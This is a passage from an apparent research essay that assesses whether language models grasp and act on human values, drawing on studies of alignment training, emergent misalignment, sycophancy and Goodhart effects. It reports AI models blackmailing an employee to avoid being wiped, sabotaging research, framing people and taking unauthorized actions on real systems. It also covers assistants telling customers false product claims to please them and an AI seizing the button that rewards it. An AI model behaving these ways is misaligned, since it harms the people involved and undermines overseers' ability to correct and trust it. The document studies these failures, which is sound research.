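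One objection is that an ordinary person's judgment is too low a standard, since Yudkowsky's complexity thesis is about idealized preferences. Barnett replies that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers to the judgments "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. He also points out that Yudkowsky has elsewhere set a much lower bar for success, an AI that does not kill everyone. This is a fair answer about whether a model could prevent the disasters in the essay. It is less convincing about fragility, which concerns how much value a future would contain after a powerful AI had optimized it. Neither people nor models have practiced using everyday judgment to rank such futures.

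### Knowing values and caring about them

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger usually reply that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and do not give up contraception. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem lies in directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part.

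Barnett accepts that knowing human values is different from caring about them, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argues that MIRI described two ways an AI can fail its user, and that language models have reduced the first. The instructions can leave out something the user wants, or the AI may not be motivated to follow them. Soares illustrated the first failure in a 2017 talk with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom pursues its objective faithfully, but the objective omits everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like this.

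The texts that Barnett quotes support his account of the history. One of them, an article on Arbital, suggests that a rule for learning human values from evidence could be much shorter than a full description of those values, but adds that every formal proposal up to 2017 had quickly failed. MIRI therefore accepted that a short rule might exist and treated finding one as an unsolved problem. A language model that people can question is at least a partial solution. Bensinger has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

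A function that rates outcomes still has to be connected to an AI's goals. Barnett thinks having the function makes this easier, because the AI would need to care only about the function's output, not about human values in all their detail. Yudkowsky objected, in a later exchange with Barnett, that the function has to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, an AI that wanted button presses could get more of them by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control because judging an action tends to be easier than devising one and people can use other software to help monitor the AI. A shorter pointer to the function's output would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether people can supervise an AI more capable than they are.

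Barnett's distinction between understanding and identifying also depends on honesty. He says that an AI that merely understands human values might lie, but users of GPT-4 see only its answers, so they can treat those answers as a value function only as far as they trust the model to be honest. That trust was reasonable for GPT-4, but it would be much less reasonable for a capable model that could gain from misleading them, even though such a model might know human values better than GPT-4 did. The second premise therefore holds for current models if the pointer only has to extract good answers, but whether a model will act on those answers depends on its training.

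### Training a model to act on what it knows

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give the best evidence so far that training can do this. They worked on a failure that had appeared in Claude 4 and in other companies' models, using tests set in fictional situations. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Models sometimes blackmailed the employee. Two similar tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

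The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved properly. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The AI also behaved properly in these responses, but was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. In a third dataset, users faced the dilemmas instead of the AI. They asked for advice, and the AI gave thoughtful answers in line with Claude's constitution.

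| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior, average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, proper behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, proper behavior with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

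The advice data matched the largest set of test-like dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text. A plausible explanation is that examples of good behavior alone are consistent with several rules the model could learn. An AI that declines to sabotage a rival might be following a rule about rivals, a rule about suspicious emails, or a general commitment to honesty. Explaining the choice excludes most of these. We would expect this result if the model already had the relevant concepts and training only had to indicate which to use.

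Three million tokens is about 12 megabytes of text, which is tiny compared with the pretraining data but much longer than a one-line instruction. The wording also mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each piece of advice and then revised it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, misaligned behavior rose to 19 percent, almost as high as with no added training. So ordinary advice about ethics was not enough to target the intended values, even when it came from the same model that wrote the revisions.

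Training on documents can also set the pointer. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, before teaching it to chat. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values between pretraining and the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This strongly supports the premise that training can set a pointer, but it also means that the usual examples of good behavior don't by themselves determine which values a model will adopt.

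Finding such training no longer takes much human effort. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched for ways to train models out of ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. If a single pointer controlled all ten, fixing one should also improve the other nine. Claude worked on one kind of failure at a time, which does not test that prediction.

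### How far good behavior spreads

The fourth premise got support from emergent misalignment, in which training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in general. Yudkowsky, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, wrote that he would not have predicted the result and that it was "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. It suggested to him that good traits, even a technical one like writing secure code, had become tangled together in "a central preference vector". If so, training a model in one good habit might make it better at everything.

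He said the practical benefit is that developers can change an AI's internals by training its visible behavior. This works if the AI's good behavior holds together like a solid lump. If it is a collection of loosely connected parts, training one part does little to the rest.

Yudkowsky did not think this would make a superintelligent AI safe. He thought the traits are tangled because current models are badly organized inside, like someone who has memorized a million routes through a town without forming a map. He expects a more capable AI to separate its preferences from its knowledge, which would untangle the traits. So he took the result to mean that people may get more useful work out of AI before it becomes dangerous. Mowshowitz also expects the effect to peak as models improve. A somewhat stronger model would more readily associate insecure code with malice, while a much stronger one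 might treat the lesson as applying only to code.

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are better evidence for the premise because they directly tested whether good behavior spreads. Training a model on giving advice in a chat improved its behavior in a very different situation, where it had access to a company's email and could blackmail someone. The model trained on advice also did best on an automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. Neither result would be likely if the pointer governed only the kind of situation in the training data.

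The same research contains clear cases where training did not carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That training worked well in chat but much less well once the model could use tools and act on its own. Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

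Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, takes a more pessimistic view of the overall record. Seven months after the company released *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' advice data was the best of many datasets they tried, whereas Lindsey describes what commonly happens. Lindsey's statement is a judgment in an account of research plans and includes no success rate to compare with the table above, but it probably draws on more attempts than any single paper reports.

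The behavior of Claude models outside these experiments supports Lindsey. By May 2026 Anthropic was applying the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model, starting with Opus 4.5. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior. But they are evidence against the premise, because a pointer that governed conduct broadly should have worked in a cybersecurity exercise too.

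The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of ChatGPT, which will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions but has also encouraged them. For Yudkowsky and Soares, this illustrates the gap between having a concept of goodness and being motivated by it. A gentler interpretation is that the concept drives some of ChatGPT's behavior, but other habits, such as agreeing with users, sometimes override it. On either interpretation, how much of a model's behavior the concept influences depends heavily on training, and no one can yet predict it reliably.

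### Easy to set and easy to unset

If training can easily set the pointer, it can presumably also easily move it somewhere else. This is the symmetry objection, and several results support it. Retraining on a small amount of harmful data undid HARC, and training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly malicious. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, described another case in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as someone's favorite soup and composer. The facts fit Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A safety audit that checked each fact separately would have passed the data, because no single fact was objectionable.

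Such a change could happen by accident. Mowshowitz imagines a hedge fund that retrains a model purely to maximize profit, or a spy agency that prepares one for use against its enemies. Someone could also make the change deliberately. A company that releases a well-behaved model with open weights may in effect be releasing a malicious version too, since anyone can download the model and retrain it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considered emergent misalignment bad news for a related reason. Turner already knew that good behavior could generalize, but the result also showed that a model could learn something much broader than its trainers intended.

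None of this counts against the claim that values are compact. If K(V|M) is again the length of the pointer to human values, the pointer to their opposite is hardly any longer:

K(−V|M) ≤ K(V|M) + c

A program for the exact opposite of human values can run the program for human values and reverse the sign of the result, which adds only a small constant c to its length. So if a short pointer to human values exists, a short pointer to their opposite must exist too. We should expect this symmetry if the compact-values reading is right. Similarly, anyone can change the setting on a thermostat, but that is not evidence of how hard the heating system was to build.

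The symmetry is imperfect, though, which weakens the support that emergent misalignment seems to give. A model counts as misaligned in these experiments if it gives bad enough answers of any kind, and there are many more ways to do that than to match human values exactly. Making a model misaligned with a few thousand examples is therefore poor evidence that a few thousand examples could bring it exactly to human values. *Teaching Claude Why* is more relevant because it moved models in the desired direction, but even there the tests measured how rarely the model did something clearly wrong. A model could pass all of them and still have values that differ from V in ways that no test examined.

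The objection is strongest against the claim that values are secure. For the future to go well, the pointer has to stay where developers put it, through all later training and despite anyone who wants to move it. The argument needs this as a fifth premise. Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They took models that had trained on documents about the constitution and trained them further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. The improvement lasted, and behavior continued to get better. But they chose training tasks that reward harmlessness, so nothing in this stage pushed the pointer away from where it was set. They also say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning on difficult technical tasks can reward cheating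 by mistake.

An easily moved pointer also lets developers correct a mistake with little data once they discover it. Nadaf blocked broad misconduct during harmful training, which suggests that a compact pointer may also be easier to guard, although the method blocked other learning too. Whether ease of change helps or hurts depends on who controls the weights and whether they notice a problem. Being able to change the model back doesn't help when someone has stolen the weights, or when the developer doesn't know that 90 facts about soup and music have changed the model's character.

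### What survives

The argument succeeds for a narrower target than human values as a whole. Pretrained models have a usable grasp of everyday morality, and a fairly small amount of carefully written text can make them act on it much more often, sometimes in situations unlike the training. A developer in 2026 doesn't have to list everything that matters about rescuing someone from a fire. Avoiding the need for such a list would have seemed a major achievement when Yudkowsky wrote about the Outcome Pump, and it removes one reason for expecting AI to go wrong.

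Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic than this about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want. He thinks the choice would be close and that he would probably pick Claude. If he is right, at least one model's values were already about as good a starting point as a typical person's. No experiment has tested this, because nobody can carry out the ideal reflection. Hubinger remains very worried about future models, so he does not think success with today's models settles the matter.

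The claim that the pointer governs conduct broadly is the weakest of the four. It has held for some training but not for much of the rest, and the failures have tended to occur where models act on their own, which is where the fragility-of-value argument applies. It is also unclear what the successful training achieved. After training on advice, Claude's behavior and its explanations of why blackmail is wrong both became much better, but a model that had learned in detail what Anthropic approves of could have improved in both ways.

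## The case that models follow a coarse proxy for approval

A model that does whatever its raters approve of will usually behave like one that shares their values, because people mostly approve of good answers. To tell the two apart, we need cases where approval conflicts with those values, and a clear idea of what the first model would do in them.

### What an approval proxy would do

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare responses and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. An approval proxy is a model's internal estimate of how favorably these people would judge a response. The hypothesis is that models use this estimate to choose what to write, and that the estimate is coarse, meaning that it depends on far fewer considerations than human values do.

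Two cruder mechanisms could also explain why one direction controls refusal. One is a word detector, which reacts to harmful-sounding words in the request. The other is a refusing habit, a general readiness to decline that rises or falls for all requests together. An approval proxy differs from both because it also affects answers that have nothing to do with refusal.

| Situation | Word detector | Approval proxy | Human values |
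|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process | Declines | Answers | Answer |
| Someone asks for a scam email but calls it a "friendly account reminder" | Answers | Declines if raters would notice the scam | Decline |
| Someone shows a hopeless business plan and asks whether to quit their job for it | No effect | Praises the plan | Warn them |

The refusal experiments include no case like the one in the last row, so they can't test the hypothesis well. Their results fit the cruder mechanisms at least as easily. Steering along any of 11 refusal directions produced much the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusal, which is what we would expect if refusal were a habit. OLMo's refusals also seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm.

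The hypothesis makes three predictions of its own. Suppose a rater's approval is the sum of points for kindness, correctness, polish and agreement with the rater. A response with 6 points for kindness and 2 for polish gets the same total as one with 2 and 6, and training uses only the total. First, then, a model that keeps only an estimate of the total will confuse different kinds of good. Second, if polish usually accompanies correctness and is easier to detect, the estimate can rely on polish, so the model will favor surface features over the values they accompany. Third, the model's errors should cluster where raters approve of something bad or dislike something good. The third prediction is the most distinctive, because a model that merely understood values poorly would make mistakes on hard questions of every kind.

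### Moral worth, grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse different kinds of good. They took 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd and wrote four versions of each, from flawless to full of grammatical errors. In the resulting 68 sentences, the morality of the action is unrelated to the grammar. A second set of 68 keeps the grammar correct and adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

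Human volunteers rated the first set for morality or for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Their morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water.

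The next table shows how closely several models' ratings followed what they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed morality instead.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human moral ratings | Price ratings: with actual price | Price ratings: with the model's own moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
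| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The closed models, except the old GPT-3.5, distinguished morality from grammar, though GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite confused morality with price. Some open models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, avoided both mistakes. The price results may overstate the problem, because the prompt was to "rate the sentence" in terms of the value of the object in it, and a weak model could easily have rated the whole sentence instead.

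Atrocities and bad grammar are both unusual in text, so the models' ratings might have reflected rarity. Cho and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-7B with sentences that were about equally predictable for the model at each level of grammar. The correlation between its moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

The same experiment also provides evidence against a coarse proxy. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated 0.97 with human moral ratings and only 0.06 with grammar. If the model used a single vague scale of goodness, bad grammar should have lowered its moral ratings too, but moral content affected its grammar ratings and not the reverse. The choice of sentences may explain part of this, since they cover nearly the whole moral range while their grammatical errors are ordinary. Even so, a model with only a single vague scale could hardly have matched people's moral judgments so closely.

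To find the cause, the researchers computed a morality direction from 48 sentences about virtuous actions and 48 about harmful ones, and built a grammar direction similarly. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions' readings on the 68 sentences had a correlation of 0.75. Intervening on the morality direction in the middle layers brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ones. It also raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

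The intervention that appeared to repair the ratings was stronger than ordinary ablation, which had not given reliable results in preliminary checks. Cho and colleagues replaced the activation x with x − 2(x · r)r, where r is the morality direction. This flips the sign of the activation's component along r, so 2.6 becomes −2.6, whereas ablation would set it to zero. If the grammar ratings had depended on that component alone, flipping it should have reversed the bias and given atrocities the higher ratings. More plausibly, the flipped component canceled moral information that reached the answer by other routes. After the intervention, the model's moral ratings on a separate set of scenarios still correlated with human ratings at 0.68, down from 0.92, so much of its moral knowledge lay outside that direction. The experiment is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other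 ratings, but it does not show that the interference runs through one direction.

The confusion also doesn't seem to come from approval. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap between directions in pretrained models that had never received feedback from raters. They suspect that it comes from ordinary language, where "good" is used for deeds, sentences and watches alike. The first prediction therefore fails for several of the more recent models, and it holds for some others for a reason that has little to do with approval.

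### Surface features and deeper values

The second prediction needs a test in which a value and a surface feature first go together and then separate. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built one from invented users choosing between AI tools. In one case the user is picking software to review contracts:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| The user's past choices (always the first option) | Avoids harming people, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, always works the same way |
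| The test question | Avoids harming people, always works the same way | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

The user's past choices could reflect either a concern about harm or a preference for adaptable software. In the test question, these two motives favor different options, and the model must predict which option the user would choose. The researchers used 11 values, including justice, honesty and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. They confirmed that people regard the values as deeper than the features.

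In about 105,000 trials, nine models predicted the option with the user's apparent value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason first lowered the average to 25 percent, apparently because they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to generalize the deeper value raised the average only to 33 percent.

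The 30 percent score measures an assumption about people that the models had before they saw any examples. A model starts with some odds that the user cares about the value and not the surface feature. Each past choice is equally likely under either explanation, so it leaves those odds unchanged. More examples should therefore make no difference, and the score stayed at about 30 percent whether the model saw 5, 20 or 40 of them.

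That assumption might be reasonable. Someone who has picked adaptable software 40 times may simply like adaptable software, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice with the deeper value is not always right. They also don't report how people score on the test. In a related check, people predicted the expected choice 91 percent of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred. Models also did well on this check, so they can evidently recognize a value in an option once they know which one to look for, but they have trouble working out that a value was behind the earlier choices.

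The benchmark also measures what a model infers a user would choose. The model's own values could be quite different, just as a doctor may expect patients to judge her by her manner and still care more about curing them. The result bears on the approval proxy only by analogy with RLHF, where a preferred response also differs from the rejected one in many ways at once. If RLHF training leans toward surface features as these models did, it will produce a shallow proxy. But adjusting a model's weights is a different process from giving it examples in a prompt. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

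### Pleasing answers and true ones

The third prediction has more direct support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that knows more about the products than its customer does. The customer wants a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product has it. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about that product and counted how often it claimed that the feature was there. These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction:

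| What the assistant knows | Claims the feature is there, before | Claims the feature is there, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The assistant became more accurate where the truth would please the customer and far less accurate where it would not, as the hypothesis predicts. A habit of saying yes would also explain much of this pattern, although the assistant still said yes less often when it knew the feature was missing.

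Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. After training on approval, these beliefs stayed largely accurate, but the assistant's claims to customers no longer followed them closely.

The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by an overlapping group. It compared customers' satisfaction with a separate measure of how well they did. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8. As training for immediate satisfaction went on, ratings rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to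 buy nothing.

The remedy was to show raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave their rating. Satisfaction and the customer's real benefit then rose together. This suggests that the original problem was that raters could not yet see the outcome, and that a proxy for approval improves as its raters become better informed. However, the raters were mostly another language model playing the customer, and the assistants were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

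Similar evidence comes from commercial chatbots and real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to cases where the community had decided they were. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

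Cheng and colleagues then had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet they rated its responses as better. The study's 2025 preprint reports a 9 percent difference in rated quality. Developers who train models on such ratings would reward flattery.

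But the study doesn't trace the models' flattery to that kind of training. The models also declined to side with the author in about half of the Reddit cases, so pleasing the user can't fully explain their answers. And since the study included only cases where the human verdict was against the author, the models could err only by siding with the author. The shopping experiment is better evidence about the cause because it compared the same model before and after training.

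### Concepts close to human values

Soares doubts that an AI would learn the right values because many other concepts lie close to them. For example, a writer who asks whether a novel is ready for publishers might say they want honesty, give the highest rating to praise, and, after thirty rejections, wish someone had criticized the second chapter. What people say they want, what they approve of at the time, and what they would approve of in hindsight are different concepts, and all three may differ from what they would want after thinking everything through. If the writer asks only for a spelling mistake to be fixed, the same answer would satisfy all four.

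RLHF labels record approval, even when it differs from value. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, raters prefer the better response in 980 and a worse but flattering one in the other 20. A model that predicts ratings from approval can match all 1,000, while one that predicts them from value gets 20 wrong, so those 20 examples favor learning approval, which is the wrong concept.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the response it expects to win. On each of the 20 conflicting examples, the approval model gives the actual winner a probability of 0.9 and the value model gives it 0.1, so each example favors approval by a factor of 9, and all 20 together favor it by a factor of 9^20, or about 2^63. If each extra bit in a pointer halves a goal's chances, as assumed earlier, the pointer to human values would have to be about 63 bits shorter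 than the pointer to approval for the two goals to be equally likely. Real training does not follow these assumptions exactly, but collecting more ratings of the same kind would favor approval even more.

Better labels would help, and one way to get them is to show raters the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues took another approach, training Claude on advice that it had revised with its constitution in view. A careful reader's approval is much closer to human values than a hurried customer's. But it is still approval, so training on it may not remove a mistake that the careful reader would also miss.

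The argument from nearby concepts gives less support to the claim that the proxy is coarse. Predicting what many different people will approve of requires detailed knowledge of them, including their moral views. Llama-3-8B learned something close to "say yes", but a more capable model could learn a subtle account of approval that covers nearly everything people care about and goes wrong only where people misjudge their own interests. Such a proxy would be hard to distinguish from human values in ordinary use. The fragility-of-value argument concerns how much would still be lost if a powerful AI pursued it.

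### Knowledge, refusals and advice

The approval proxy is a poor explanation of what information models have. Even Qwen2.5-7B matched human moral judgments almost perfectly, although it muddled grammar and price. The shopping assistant still had the information about which products lacked the feature when it told customers that those products had it.

The hypothesis explains refusals only somewhat better, since OLMo's refusals rely on a crude cue for harm and Llama's draw on broad moral content. It best explains the advice and information that models give when the truth is unwelcome, but the single-direction experiments did not study that behavior.

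An experiment could test whether flattery and refusal both depend on approval. Researchers could collect pairs of equally good answers in which raters like one more than the other, subtract the average activations for the less-liked answers from those for the better-liked ones, and ablate the resulting direction. If the model then flattered users less and its refusals also changed, that would be direct evidence that both depend on approval. If only the flattery changed, refusal would need a separate explanation, such as a signal of harm or a habit of declining.

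## Whether a slightly wrong value direction would be disastrous

Suppose researchers found a direction whose reading measures, with only a slight error, how good an outcome is for people. According to the fragility thesis, a powerful AI that pursued a high reading could still bring about a future with almost no value. The result depends on what the error is and how hard the AI or its training pushes the reading up.

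### How a good proxy can fail at the extremes

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people often take Yudkowsky's lesson to be that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to lead to worthless outcomes. On this view, optimizing for two slightly different value systems can lead to very different outcomes. Optimization here means searching possible outcomes for the one that scores highest, and it becomes more extreme as the search covers more of them.

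The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen relies on extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system beyond the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a model trained to score responses as human raters would. If longer answers are always better in its training data, it may learn that length is always good. A chatbot trained to raise its score will then keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Weak optimization would not reveal the problem, because the answers would stay within the range of lengths in the training data.

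Applied to values, the argument is that right and slightly wrong values agree about familiar outcomes, but a powerful AI can choose from a far larger set. If the two are uncorrelated across that set, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong values should be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing that people want.

Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation would disappear. It would also apply to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with life in an experience machine, which are two of Yudkowsky's examples of lost value. If every small difference in values were disastrous, many people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. That is possible, but it is a reason to ask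 whether some differences matter much less than others.

### Omitted goods and wrong weights

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when a whole value is missing. She compares this to a face without a nose, which looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and someone writing down human values from memory might similarly forget boredom. But systems that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, and a system that learns values from a great deal of data should likewise make smaller errors of a different kind.

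A toy example shows why the kind of error matters. An AI divides 100 units of resources between two goods, a and b, and the true value of the result is √(ab). The value is highest, at 50, when the split is even, and it is zero if either good is missing. The AI chooses whichever split maximizes its proxy for this value.

| Proxy | Split chosen (a, b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √(ab), the true value | 50, 50 | 50 |
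| a^0.6 × b^0.4 | 60, 40 | 49 |
| a^0.9 × b^0.1 | 90, 10 | 30 |
| a alone | 100, 0 | 0 |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | 100, 0 | 0 |

The second proxy has somewhat wrong weights and loses only 2 percent of the value, which supports Grace's view. The fourth proxy omits b and loses all of the value, as in Yudkowsky's examples.

Grace doubts that anyone can describe values that are close enough to human ones to survive extensive training and yet disastrous. The last proxy is a possible counterexample if the training data contains only fairly balanced splits. It gives the two goods nearly equal weights, and for any split between 40/60 and 60/40 it is within 3 percent of the true value. But it adds the goods together, so it treats more of a as a full replacement for b. Each unit of a adds slightly more to the score than the unit of b it replaces, so the AI keeps trading until no b is left. A few very uneven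 examples in the training data would expose the mistake.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about AIs that care about everything people care about but trade the goods off differently. With enough power, such an AI reaches an outcome where no good can increase without another decreasing. If one such outcome is nearly worthless to people, there is a proxy objective that includes every good and still leads to it. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many cheap meals as possible to miserable customers.

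How much value is lost also depends on what is physically possible. Suppose people value 2a + b while the AI values a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 100, the AI produces only b, and people get half the value they could have had, 100 out of 200. If the limit is instead that a² + b² can be at most 100², producing more of one good means giving up increasing amounts of the other. The AI then produces about 45 of a and 89 of b, and people lose about a fifth of the possible value, getting 179 out of 224.

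In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied goals that omit something. In their model every good uses up resources, and if the AI settles on a final outcome, it will have driven each omitted good to its minimum. This need not be a disaster. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about the sum of four things: ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers specify only the first two and the others can't fall below zero, the system produces about 7.1 of each specified good, for a total of about 14. Losing half the goods therefore reduces the total value by only 29 percent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit, provided the omitted goods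 can fall far enough.

Fragility therefore depends partly on whether human values combine more like a sum or a product. Most people's reactions to the boredom story seem to fit a product, since they don't think a huge amount of pleasure makes up for the total absence of novelty. If they are right, an AI could fail badly even if it included every human value, because it could treat goods as interchangeable when they are not.

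### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy's errors may also be spread unevenly across outcomes. If a proxy and true value follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, an option's expected value is 0.9 times its proxy score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. An option that scores 5 on the proxy, a score reached by about one option in 3.5 million, has an expected value of 4.5, so an AI with this proxy would do very well. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of shortfall regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest kind to deal with.

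But a correlation of 0.9 is also compatible with no gain at all. A proxy could equal true value for almost every option but overrate about one in 43,000, picked at random, by 100 standard deviations, and the correlation would still be 0.9. Yet among options that score at least 5 on this proxy, the overrated ones would outnumber the excellent ones by about 1,700 to 1 and would be only average in true value. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because a check of 1,000 random options would show perfect agreement about 98 percent of the time.

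The two proxies differ in the tails of their errors. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, and the second proxy is a simple imitation of this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a proxy as true value plus an independent error, and ask what happens as an AI raises the minimum score it accepts. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit. But it falls back to that of an average option if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value.

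Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, including one with 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary reward models, but the good result also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors often are not.

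### What clear cases leave out

A direction found by contrasting two sets of clear cases gives no independent weight to anything the sets contain equally. If novelty is equally present in both, the direction omits it, and omitting a value is the kind of error that can destroy everything of value.

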